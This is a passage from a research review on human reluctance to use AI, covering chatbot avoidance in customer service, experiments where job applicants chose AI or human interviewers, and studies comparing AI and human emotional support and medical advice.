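Some customers who avoid a company's chatbot use a different AI. In the Gartner survey mentioned earlier, from February and March 2026, only 7% of customers had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact with customer service. They were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT, which would be roughly a fifth of them. Gibson (2026) reports in *Customers prefer third-party GenAI to chatbots* that the use of outside tools for service problems had nearly doubled in a year, while the use of company chatbots had not changed detectably since 2022.

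This fits better with a reluctance to use the company's own bot, which customers may expect to fail or to protect the company's interests, than with a general dislike of AI. The 27% of respondents who said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience also support this explanation, although the question was hypothetical.

Part of the gap has more ordinary explanations. Outside tools are always available, whereas many companies offer no chatbot or make theirs hard to find. The tools also do different jobs, since a customer can ask ChatGPT how to reset a router or word a complaint, but only the company's system can issue a refund. Someone who used an outside tool may also have phoned the company afterwards, so the survey does not show that outside tools replaced the company's customer service.

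The largest gap in Gartner's survey is between customers' openness to chatbots and their use of them. Of the customers surveyed, 49% were open to using a company chatbot if one was available, while 7% had used one. Gartner's analyst Eric Keller blames past bad experiences. But the question's wording allows for customers whose company had no chatbot, so the 42-point difference combines lack of access with refusal, and the survey can't separate the two. Even customers open to chatbots wanted access to a human agent, since 87% of all customers called it essential when companies use generative AI in service.

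Two polls put avoidance much higher, and both come from companies that sell AI service systems. Twilio surveyed 7,652 consumers in 18 countries and other markets. *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% of the Australians in that survey said they try to avoid AI agents and speak to a person. The article does not give the exact question, which matters because far more people would say yes to "have you ever tried" than to "do you usually try". Australians were also the most likely to feel frustrated or undervalued when a company sent them to a bot (57%, compared with 37% overall).

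Twilio's poll found that Australians spend 101 seconds on average trying to reach a person, while an AI interaction saves 63 seconds. That saving depends on the bot solving the problem, and only 25% of the Australians said that AI agents do so most or all of the time without a human. For the others, the extra effort to reach a person may well be worth it, for the same reason that Kagan's customers could sensibly avoid a chatbot that fails more often than it succeeds.

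*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,001 American adults commissioned by Parloa, which makes AI agents for call centres. More than half admitted to trying to get round a chatbot. According to the article's summary, most Americans resort to yelling "human" or "person", but the text gives the figure as 43.9% of those who try to get round the bot, or about a quarter of all respondents.

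Neither poll is strong evidence of how many people avoid AI. Respondents were recalling their own behaviour, and both sponsors profit if companies conclude that their current bots are bad and that better ones would win customers over. Parloa's poll fits the second conclusion, with 85% of respondents saying they would be very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that resolved nine out of ten issues.

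## Job applicants offered a human or an AI interviewer

Most chatbot users in Kagan's survey said the company had not offered them a choice. In 2025, a recruitment firm in the Philippines did offer thousands of job applicants a choice between a human and an AI interviewer, and 78% of those who chose picked the AI. This is the strongest single result against the idea that people generally avoid AI services, because the applicants wanted a real job and were then interviewed the way they had chosen.

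*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the experiment, which covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs between March and June. The firm, PSG Global Solutions, recruits call-centre workers for large American and European companies, and the jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. PSG supplied the data, and Jabarian became its unpaid adviser after the study ended. However, Jabarian and Henkel had registered the design, including the group offered a choice of interviewer, before the experiment began (*Voice AI and Job Interviews*, 2025).

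### How the interviews worked

The researchers divided 67,056 eligible applications at random. They assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the applicant choose in the other 13,396. The AI, a voice agent called Anna, interviewed applicants by phone and asked follow-up questions. It used the same guide as the human recruiters, with up to 14 topics such as the commute, past jobs and expected pay. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes, and applicants then sat a half-hour test of English and analytical skills.

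A human recruiter made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the test scores, so applicants were choosing only who would ask the questions.

Anna's opening script told applicants that they were talking to an AI and that a human would make the decision. People assigned to the AI got the same invitation as for a human interview, so they first learned this on the call. People with a choice knew about the AI when they chose, but the web page where remote applicants chose did not mention who would make the decision, so some of them may have picked the AI believing that it would.

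### How applicants reacted to the AI

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative gain of 12%. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. These rates count everyone in each group, including people who never finished the interview. If the AI had driven many applicants away, it would have had to interview the rest far better than a person to produce such gains. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired through the AI were no less productive.

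In 5% of the AI interviews with a transcript, the applicant said they did not want to go on talking to an AI. This measure is similar to the one in the German experiment, where about half of the people assigned a chatbot dropped out. But the transcripts cover only about half of all applications, so the 5% excludes people who never answered the phone. The 5% is still far below the 22% who picked a human when they could. Many applicants who would have preferred a person probably accepted the AI when the alternative was losing the interview.

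Applicants who finished the interview seem to have rated the two kinds about equally. When asked how likely they were to recommend the firm to a friend, on a scale from 1 to 10, those assigned to the AI averaged 8.97 and those assigned to a human averaged 8.84, a difference that could be due to chance. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to than a human but no more stressful. They accepted about 92% of job offers after an AI interview and 94% after a human one, which could also be due to chance.

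Only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and its most quoted finding is based on few answers. Among respondents, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI said the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% (22 people) of those interviewed by a person.

### Why most people chose the AI

The survey did not ask applicants why they had chosen the AI. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists three reasons the researchers think likely: convenience, a more standardised interview, and a belief that the AI would be fairer.

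Convenience is the explanation with the most support. The page for remote applicants said an AI call "can be scheduled at your convenience", while a human interview would depend on the recruiter's availability. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian names the AI's constant availability as a key reason for the result. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the median time from application to interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a person.

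The whole process took longer with the AI, though, with a median of 22 days from application to first day at work, compared with 19 with a person. Recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after one they had conducted themselves. Applicants who picked the AI to get a job sooner were probably mistaken, but they had no way of knowing that.

Among applicants who made a choice, 82% of those applying remotely picked the AI, compared with 69% of those who had walked into a recruitment centre, where there was less to schedule. This rough comparison fits the idea that convenience mattered, but the 69% figure suggests it was not the only reason, unless the walk-in applicants expected a long wait for a free recruiter.

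The two groups are hard to compare directly because they also made their choice in different ways. A recruiter asked the walk-in applicants in person, and some may have thought it rude to ask for the AI. When a remote applicant did not choose in time, the AI phoned, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Some of the 82% may therefore have made their choice while already talking to the AI, when it was easiest to continue.

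A second explanation is that people feared a human's judgement. Jabarian reports in *Are AI Interviews Better?* that 80% of women and 76% of men chose the AI, a statistically significant difference. In Poets&Quants' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, he says that many candidates, especially women, felt less judged and less anxious with the AI. But the paper's survey found no detectable difference in stress or comfort between people assigned to the AI and people assigned to a human. Fear of sexism could explain the four-point gap between women and men, but not why most men also chose the AI. Men may have feared being judged for other things, such as their English. The next section covers emotional support, where researchers have directly measured fear of judgement as a reason for choosing AI.

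Some applicants may also have chosen the AI because they hoped for an easier interview. Those who chose it scored lower on the later tests than those who chose a person, with 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in English and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. Among applicants given no choice, those interviewed by the AI also scored about 0.09 points lower in English, perhaps because different people dropped out before the test. Subtracting this from the 0.23-point English gap leaves roughly 0.14 points, which suggests that weaker applicants preferred the AI.

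The link between English scores and choice of interviewer does not show that applicants who chose the AI expected an easier interview. Someone nervous about speaking English may prefer a machine for fear of being judged by a person. The link is also weak, since the choice of interviewer accounts for less than 1% of the variation in English scores. If applicants did expect an easier interview, they were right, as recruiters gave AI interviews slightly higher marks than the ones they had conducted themselves (2.01 against 1.90 out of 3).

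The last possible explanation is that the result reflects the kind of people who apply for these jobs. Most were in their twenties with some customer service experience, and they wanted work talking to strangers on the phone. Survey respondents were also more often optimistic about AI (47% expected it to help them at work) than pessimistic (19% expected it to harm them). Among respondents with a choice, 77% of the optimists picked the AI, but so did 65% of the pessimists, so optimism cannot explain most of the result. The experiment included no other occupation, so it cannot test whether the applicants' interest in phone work explains it.

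The data are not enough to separate these explanations, though they show that optimism about AI and fear of sexism are too weak to account for most of the 78%. The firm could isolate the effect of convenience by promising a random group of applicants that a human could also call them whenever they liked.

### Did having a choice help applicants?

If weaker applicants choose the AI more often, an employer can learn something about applicants from their choice. *Choice as Signal*, by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, uses the same experiment to examine this. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises their findings, which come from a model of how applicants and firms behave rather than from comparing real applicants' outcomes.

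An invented example shows how the signal works, though the link between ability and choice is somewhat stronger in it than in the experiment. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are strong and the rest are weak, and 36 of the strong and 42 of the weak choose the AI. Of the 78 who choose the AI, 46% are strong. Of the 22 who choose a person, 14 are strong, or 64%. A recruiter who knows this should think slightly less of someone who chooses the AI and considerably better of someone who chooses a person.

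Jabarian and Reshidi modelled three situations:

| Situation | Firms | Strong applicants | Weak applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms ignore the choice | Lose | Applicants gain overall | Applicants gain overall |
| Firms use the choice, applicants don't know | Gain | Gain | Lose |
| Firms use the choice, applicants know | Gain slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

In the first situation, applicants pick the interviewer who will show them at their best, and firms hire more people, including more poor matches. In the second, firms correct for this, which hurts weak applicants. In the third, the gains are smaller, presumably because weak applicants can copy strong ones by asking for a human, which makes the choice less informative. Weak applicants still do worse than they would if the firm assigned interviewers at random.

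The experiment shows no clear effect of having a choice on an applicant's chance of a job offer. The totals in the 2025 paper imply that 1,236 of the 13,396 people with a choice received an offer, or 9.2%. That falls between the rates for people assigned to a human (8.7%) and to the AI (9.7%), and both differences could be due to chance. Recruiters also had little opportunity to use an applicant's choice as a signal. Poets&Quants reports that they did not know which applicants the AI had interviewed. According to the paper, they did know, but they could not see whether remote applicants had asked for the AI.

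Under the model, the 78% is also an imperfect measure of preferences. If applicants came to suspect that asking for the AI counted against them, fewer would ask for it, even if they liked the idea.

### Recorded interviews for technology jobs

A second field experiment seems to point the other way. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators on American job boards in spring 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They told applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly varied the next step.

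| Next step | People | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live Zoom interview with a person | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview with no interviewer | 2,535 | 40% |

In the recorded interview, applicants answered five set questions alone, with a minute to practise and up to two minutes to record each answer. Some recorded video and others only audio. The invitation told about half of them that an AI would assess their answers and the rest that the hiring team would.

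Fewer than half of the people who clicked the link completed the recorded interview. Some of that loss would happen with any interview, since the Zoom group also lost 17 percentage points. The Zoom group was small, so its completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 77%, but even 58% is well above 40%.

Most of the people who quit were avoiding the recorded interview itself, and the prospect of an AI assessor explains little of the dropout. Completion was 3 percentage points lower among people who expected an AI to assess them than among those who expected a person, a difference that could be chance (p = .17). Having to record video rather than audio lowered completion more, by 6 points.

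The drop-off was about as large among applicants with the best CVs as among everyone else. Of those whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link but only 44% completed the recorded interview. College graduates were no more likely to finish than the group as a whole (41%), unlike in the German experiment, where people with more education stayed more often. Women and men clicked the link at similar rates, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete the recorded interview. There was no similar gap by race.

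These women might have fared better with the AI than with a person. Among people who finished, the AI scored women higher than the professional recruiters did, and the share of women on a shortlist based on its scores was over 10 percentage points higher. Its scores also predicted how applicants' careers would be going a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did.

To find out why people quit, Avery and colleagues gave 606 people with matching skills an imaginary invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. They reasoned that an applicant will do an interview if

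chance of success × value of the job − cost of the interview ≥ value of the alternatives

Participants thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants to the recorded interview and 21% to the live one. Their guesses imply 165 applicants finishing the recorded interview and 99 finishing the live one. Suppose an applicant values the job at $5,000 and would pay $40 to avoid the time and stress of an interview. The live interview is worth doing because a 1-in-99 chance at the job is worth about $51, but the recorded one isn't, because a 1-in-165 chance is worth about $30.

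Participants also rated the recorded interview as less fair (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10). After the researchers controlled for these two beliefs and several others, the format made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to finish. The evidence on competition is better than the evidence on fairness. The researchers told a random half of participants that the employer had invited 75% of applicants and the other half that it had invited 3%, and the 75% group rated themselves less likely to finish (6.5 against 8.5). Nobody varied fairness this way, and people who had already said they would probably quit may have called the process unfair to justify quitting.

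### Why the results differ

The two experiments measured different things. Applicants in the Philippines who turned down the AI got a human interviewer instead, so they lost little by choosing a person, while applicants in the American experiment who didn't want to make a recording had to give up the job. The American applicants are more comparable to the Philippine applicants assigned to the AI, few of whom refused it once they were on the phone.

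The interviews also differed in that Anna asked questions, reacted to the answers and could explain what it meant, while the American platform only recorded applicants speaking. A recorded interview also suggests to applicants that the employer has invited many people, since each interview costs the firm almost nothing. PSG interviewed most applicants whether a human or the AI asked the questions, so being offered the AI probably didn't make applicants think their chances were worse. The jobs were different too, and programmers may have had more alternatives than people applying to call centres.

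*Better Together* (2025) reports a hiring experiment in which only about 25% of the people invited completed a live interview with an AI that asked follow-up questions. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, at least twice as long as most of those in the Philippines. The comparison group had no interview, so the experiment cannot show how many applicants would have skipped an equally long interview with a person.

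People may object more to an AI that helps decide their future than to one that interviews them. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports an experiment on 4,562 jobseekers, some of whom were told that an AI would match them with employers. About a quarter fewer of them took part than of those who were told that a person would do the matching or weren't told who would. Because the groups differed only in what they were told, the mention of AI must have caused the drop, either directly or, as the paper's subtitle suggests, by changing how much competition people expected.

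The share of people who say they would refuse is higher still. According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a 2023 Pew survey found that about two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. By comparison, the loss was about a quarter when real jobseekers learned that an AI would do the matching, and about 3 percentage points when Avery's applicants learned that an AI would assess their recordings. Avery's applicants had applied before they found out, and the people most opposed to AI in hiring may never apply to companies known to use it.

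## Emotional support from a person or an AI

Fear of being judged may have led some of the Philippine applicants to choose an AI interviewer, and it also seems to affect whether people confide in a person or an AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites recent surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

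Good experiments have given conflicting results on whether people prefer emotional support from a person or an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants picked a person in about 60% of choices. But in the three experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), between 63% and 76% of participants picked the AI.

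Researchers from both teams also wrote a review together, *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that people still prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it or when they rate the AI's empathy more highly. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Shi's results.

### Two decks of cards

Wenger and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first two, participants read 20 short descriptions of painful events, such as arriving at your parents' house to find that your father has died in his sleep, and imagined that each had happened to them. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and received a consoling message from the source they had chosen. Five research assistants had written the human messages in advance, and GPT-4o wrote the others. Participants rated, among other things, how empathetic each message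 was and how much it made them feel cared for.

In the third experiment, the researchers used better human messages, some from trained crisis responders and some that raters had picked as highly empathetic. In the fourth, people described six of their own experiences and chose whether a person or an AI would reply to each. They knew they would receive real replies to two of the six, so their choices had consequences.

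| Experiment | People | Choices that went to a person | How much higher people rated the AI's messages (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined suffering, online panel | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Imagined suffering, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Imagined good and bad events, better human messages, students | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Their own experiences, online panel | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

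Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox", since people preferred the source whose messages they liked less. However, the preference for people was weak, and few participants refused AI entirely. The number who never picked it was 5 of 152 in the first experiment, 0 of 196 in the second and 13 of 195 in the third. In the second experiment, 69% of participants chose the human deck more often than the AI deck, 16% chose the AI deck more often and 14% chose them equally. The split would have been almost identical if every participant had had a 58% chance of choosing the human deck each time, so nearly everyone seems to have leaned slightly towards people.

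Choosing 20 times at no cost also encourages people to try both decks. People's choices differed more when they wrote about their own lives, and about a quarter of them asked for the AI most of the time.

The ratings are probably also biased in the AI's favor, because participants saw an AI message only when they had just asked for one. The AI's lead was much smaller when the human messages were better, and it then had no reliable advantage in how authentic the reply seemed or how connected people felt to whoever wrote it. Someone who wants connection can reasonably choose a person while accepting that the AI writes a more empathetic message.

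### The same words with a different label

In Wenger's experiments, the AI's messages differed from the human ones in wording and label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the label by having an AI write every reply. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional experience and read a reply that the researchers attributed to a person or an AI. Those who thought a person had written it found it more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it.

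In one of these studies, with 725 people, those who believed the author was human gave empathy ratings 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who believed it was an AI. A randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer AI model and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations among the 272 people in the final analysis. The replication is too small to show that the gap has grown, but it provides no evidence that newer models have closed it.

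The label mattered more for some kinds of message than others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which Rubin's team had the AI emphasise one part of empathy at a time. When the message mainly expressed an understanding of the person's feelings, people rated it about the same whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. When it expressed shared emotion or concern, they rated it higher if they thought a person had written it. People seem more willing to believe that a machine understands them than that it cares about them.

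Participants who suspected their human partner had used AI also rated the reply lower, although Zhao's smaller sample showed no clear sign of this.

Labelling a reply as AI-written therefore lowers its ratings, while the AI's writing raises them, and the overall result depends on which effect is larger. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to judge replies to other people's experiences. The participants preferred the AI's replies to those of crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each one. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) also found that people rated an AI's relationship advice above human advice. But people who judge a message to someone else are not looking for comfort themselves, so they may care less about whether its author can feel anything.

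### Waiting two years for a reply

Rubin's team also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person, much as Kagan and colleagues did with customer service. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, reports that the length of the wait did not affect people's choices and that some were willing to wait up to two years (40%, according to Nautilus). In another study, some people chose to wait even when the person would only read about their experience and not reply.

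The people who chose to wait expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Those who took the AI's reply mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

The two-year figure is hard to take literally, because a reply two years after a bad week is of little use. In Kagan's experiments, people changed their minds over a few seconds' wait, but they had to sit through the wait they chose. Agreeing to wait two years requires no immediate sacrifice. Some people who agreed to it may just have been saying that they valued human sympathy. Others may think an AI's sympathy is worthless, and so prefer a human reply however late it comes. Both explanations fit the finding that longer waits did not put people off.

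The other 60% took the AI's reply at once, close to the share who chose the AI in Shi's experiments. Yet journalists and researchers usually cite this study as evidence that people want a human.

### Choosing a partner for a conversation

Shi and colleagues asked participants to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and describe it in a few sentences. The researchers told them they would discuss it by text with either another participant or an AI, and asked which they would prefer. In the first study, 75.5% of the 229 participants chose the AI, as did 69.6% of the 842 in the second and 63.2% of the 823 in the third.

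The researchers think their results differ from Wenger's partly because their participants expected a conversation, while Wenger's expected a single message. People may worry more about being judged when they expect a live exchange. This explanation is plausible for Wenger's first three experiments, where participants revealed nothing about themselves that anyone could judge. It is less convincing for the fourth, where a stranger read about participants' real lives and they still chose a person 58% of the time. But that stranger sent only one message, hours later, and participants did not have to keep talking.

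Shi and colleagues' other explanation is that the human was a stranger. They use it to explain why participants in their own longer study, covered below, mostly preferred a human for personal matters. That survey didn't specify the human, so people could think of a friend or a therapist. The explanation works less well for Wenger's experiments, where the human was also a stranger. However, Wenger's decks were labeled only "HUMAN", which makes it easier to imagine someone close than "another participant", the option Shi's participants had.

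The number of choices may also have mattered. Someone who slightly prefers the AI can still try the human deck a few times in 20 draws, but Shi's participants chose only once.

### What people expected from each

Before the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with 14 statements about talking to an AI and about talking to a person, such as "I will feel understood". Shi and colleagues grouped the statements into four beliefs. For each belief, they subtracted each participant's rating of the AI from their rating of a person, then used the four differences to predict whether the participant would choose the AI or the person.

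| Belief about the person compared with the AI | Odds ratio for choosing the person | 95% confidence interval | Chance of choosing the person, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more emotional support | 3.25 | 2.62 to 4.03 | 76% |
| Is less judgemental | 2.25 | 1.86 to 2.73 | 69% |
| Gives better advice | 1.40 | 1.13 to 1.73 | 58% |
| Is more likely to keep it confidential | 1.36 | 1.14 to 1.61 | 58% |

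Each odds ratio shows the effect of a one-unit increase in that difference when the other three stay the same. The last column applies the ratio to someone otherwise equally likely to choose either partner.

The beliefs of people who chose the AI help to explain the result. On a seven-point scale, they rated a person only 0.1 points higher for emotional support, but rated the AI 1.9 points better at not judging them. People who chose a person expected 2.2 points more emotional support from the person, and saw no difference in how judgemental the two would be.

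The two groups differed by about two points on each of the four beliefs, so fear of judgement was not the only difference between them. But among people who chose the AI, the largest advantage they saw was not being judged. Avery's applicants and Kagan's customers had practical reasons to avoid a service, such as poor odds or a second queue. Here the reluctance comes from wanting human care or fearing human judgement, and someone who feels both may avoid the AI in one situation and the person in another.

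These ratings cannot prove that the beliefs caused the choices. In the first study, participants chose before they gave their ratings, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice. The researchers reversed the order in the next two studies, and the same differences in belief appeared. But someone who likes chatbots in general might rate an AI highly on everything and also choose it, without weighing any of the four qualities.

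### Getting the partner you did not choose

After participants in the second and third studies chose a partner, the researchers ignored the choice and randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or another participant. The AI was GPT-4o in the second study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third. Both the AI and the human listener were told to be supportive and empathetic, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had. Shi and colleagues use "choice congruence" to mean whether people got the partner they had asked for.

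Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human listener, and they enjoyed the conversation 1.1 points more. People who had chosen a person rated the AI's empathy about the same as a human listener's and enjoyed talking to either about equally, but were half a point more satisfied with the AI.

The people who had turned the AI down therefore had no worse an experience with it than with the human partner they preferred. This fits the definition of algorithm aversion, at least if they chose a person to get more support. They also found their human listeners 0.7 points less supportive than they had expected. The listeners were untrained members of an online panel who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with about 57 for the AI. A friend or a counsellor would presumably have been more supportive.

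Shi and colleagues conclude that AI support is better than human support only for people who choose it. This would help explain Wenger's paradox, since participants in that study also rated an AI's messages only after choosing the AI. But Ovsyannikova's raters preferred the AI even though they had not chosen a source, so Shi's conclusion may apply only to people who receive the support themselves.

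It is also unclear whether choosing made the difference. The researchers randomised which partner participants got, but not whether they were asked for a preference. People who like AI are more likely both to choose it and to enjoy talking to it, and they might have enjoyed it as much if nobody had asked. The AI's messages do not explain the difference, because a second AI rated them equally empathetic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI. To test the effect of choosing, the researchers could have let a random half of the participants choose and assigned the others a partner without asking.

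### What five minutes did to the next choice

At the end, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would want to talk to a human stranger or an AI about their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to the AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had originally wanted the AI or a person.

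This is better evidence that experience changes people's choices than the correlations with prior use in the German experiment and in Kagan's. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 people are comfortable with technology, and that 80% of them have used a chatbot and 80% would choose one for support. Among the other 50, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that using a chatbot has no effect on anyone's preferences.

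Suppose 80% of people who are comfortable with technology would choose an AI for emotional support, and 20% of other people would, whether or not they have used a chatbot. If 40 of 50 chatbot users are comfortable with technology, 34 of the 50 (68%) would choose the AI. If only 10 of 50 non-users are, 16 (32%) would. A survey would show a gap of 36 percentage points, which could be mistaken for an effect of using the chatbot. If a coin toss decided who used the chatbot, each group should contain about 25 people of each kind, and about half of each group would choose the AI. Any large gap would then have to come from using the chatbot.

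Random assignment only works this way if the groups stay comparable, and Shi's studies had some problems. Participants assigned to a person went to the AI if no partner appeared within three minutes, and a mistake in the second study sent one whole batch to the AI. To correct for this, the researchers discarded some of that batch at random and recruited more people to be paired with human partners.

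Shi and colleagues also excluded more people from the human group (about 23%, including listeners) than from the AI group (11%), mostly because of technical trouble, partners who left or conversations that were too short. They report that including everyone who had a conversation with their assigned partner did not substantially change the results.

The groups that remained were not quite alike at the start. The participant counts in the paper show how many had originally chosen the AI:

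| Partner in the conversation | People | Chose the AI beforehand | Would choose the AI next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Person | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Allowing for the difference at the start, the effect is about 19 points instead of 25, which is still large.

In the table, people who talked to a person moved sharply away from choosing the AI, while the preference of those who talked to the AI hardly changed. This suggests a different reading from the paper's, which emphasises that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. The shift away from the AI makes sense if many in that group had chosen it because they expected a stranger to judge them, since they rated human listeners 1.2 points less judgemental after the conversation than before it. People who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.1 points higher afterwards, but most of them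 had already wanted an AI.

This reading is uncertain because the studies had no group without a conversation, and the two questions differed slightly. The first offered "another participant" and the second a "human stranger", which may sound less appealing. If that wording pushed people towards the AI, the conversation with the person had an even larger effect than the table implies. The experiment shows a gap between the two groups, but not how much each conversation contributed to it.

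Participants also answered minutes after the conversation, while it was fresh in their minds, and nothing depended on their answers. Shi and colleagues suggest that some people who had not got what they asked for may have answered strategically, hoping to get the opposite of what they said.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

To see whether preferences also shift over a longer period, Shi and colleagues analysed a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already reported the trial's effects on loneliness in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two styles of voice, and to one of three kinds of topic: daily personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were grateful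 for; daily impersonal prompts, such as how historical events shaped modern technology; or anything they chose.

Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a person, so the figures do not add up to 100%.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Chose a chatbot, before and after | Chose a person, before and after |
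|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 people | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People who talked about impersonal subjects used ChatGPT every day for a month without changing their preferences, so getting used to a chatbot was evidently not enough to make people want to confide in it. The group with a free choice of topic also moved towards the AI, although only about 10% of their conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. After adjusting for people's initial choices, the odds of choosing the AI at the end were 2.25 times as high in the free-choice group as in the impersonal group, and 3.03 times as high in the personal group.

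Other studies find that prior use of AI predicts whether people avoid it, but the kind of use may matter. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails counts as a prior user, but may be no more likely than before to turn to one after a bereavement.

The impersonal group is important because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues warn that the season or holidays could have caused changes across the whole sample. But these would have affected all three groups, so they cannot explain why only two moved towards the AI.

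The main weakness is dropout. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the analysis. The personal group was also much keener on chatbots than the impersonal group before the conversations began (31.6% against 20.2%). If the groups were about the same size, a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. People who disliked discussing their lives with an AI may have been more likely to drop out when asked to do it, just as the people least comfortable with chatbots left the German experiment. Controlling for starting preferences deals with part of this problem. But a month of personal conversations might have put off the people who left, had they stayed, and the 11.6-point rise does not include them.

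In the same trial, the researchers also measured things that they did not assign, and those results support weaker conclusions. People whose conversations contained more messages in which the AI validated their feelings were more likely to choose the AI at the end, with an odds ratio of 1.98 for each standard deviation. So were people who shared more of their problems (1.91). Validation may have led people to choose the AI, or people who already wanted to confide in a machine may have told it more and received more sympathy in return.

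The same difficulty affects the most worrying result, that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end and saw less of other people. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for their loneliness at the start, but someone whose month was going badly may have both talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier.

The trial measured what people said they would do, so it can't show whether anyone stopped calling a friend. Even in the personal group, 72% chose a person at the end, and some of them also chose the chatbot.

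## Medical advice from a clinician or an AI

Researchers usually study reactions to an AI's medical advice by asking people to rate it. Fewer have measured whether people decline to seek advice from an AI, which is much closer to avoidance.

### The fear of being treated as an average case

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) reported a series of experiments on whether people would accept care from a machine in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, published three years before ChatGPT appeared. They defined medical AI as any machine that uses an algorithm or statistical model to do part of a clinician's work, including programs that read scans as well as chatbots.

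In the first experiment, people were less likely to seek care from an AI than from a comparable human. In the second, they would pay more to switch from an AI to a human than from a human to an AI. Both experiments measured whether people would seek care from an AI, not just what they thought of it.

Three further experiments covered machines that outperformed people. Participants read how accurate two providers had been in the past, then marked their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. When a human and an AI were equally accurate, people leaned towards the human. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that people leaned towards the AI whenever it was the more accurate of the two:

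| Service | AI slightly more accurate | AI much more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

In the 2019 paper's data, people preferred a better AI to a worse doctor, though less strongly than they preferred a better doctor to a worse one. The paper described this as resistance to AI even when AI performed better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They see a dislike of machines as one consideration that price and accuracy can outweigh.

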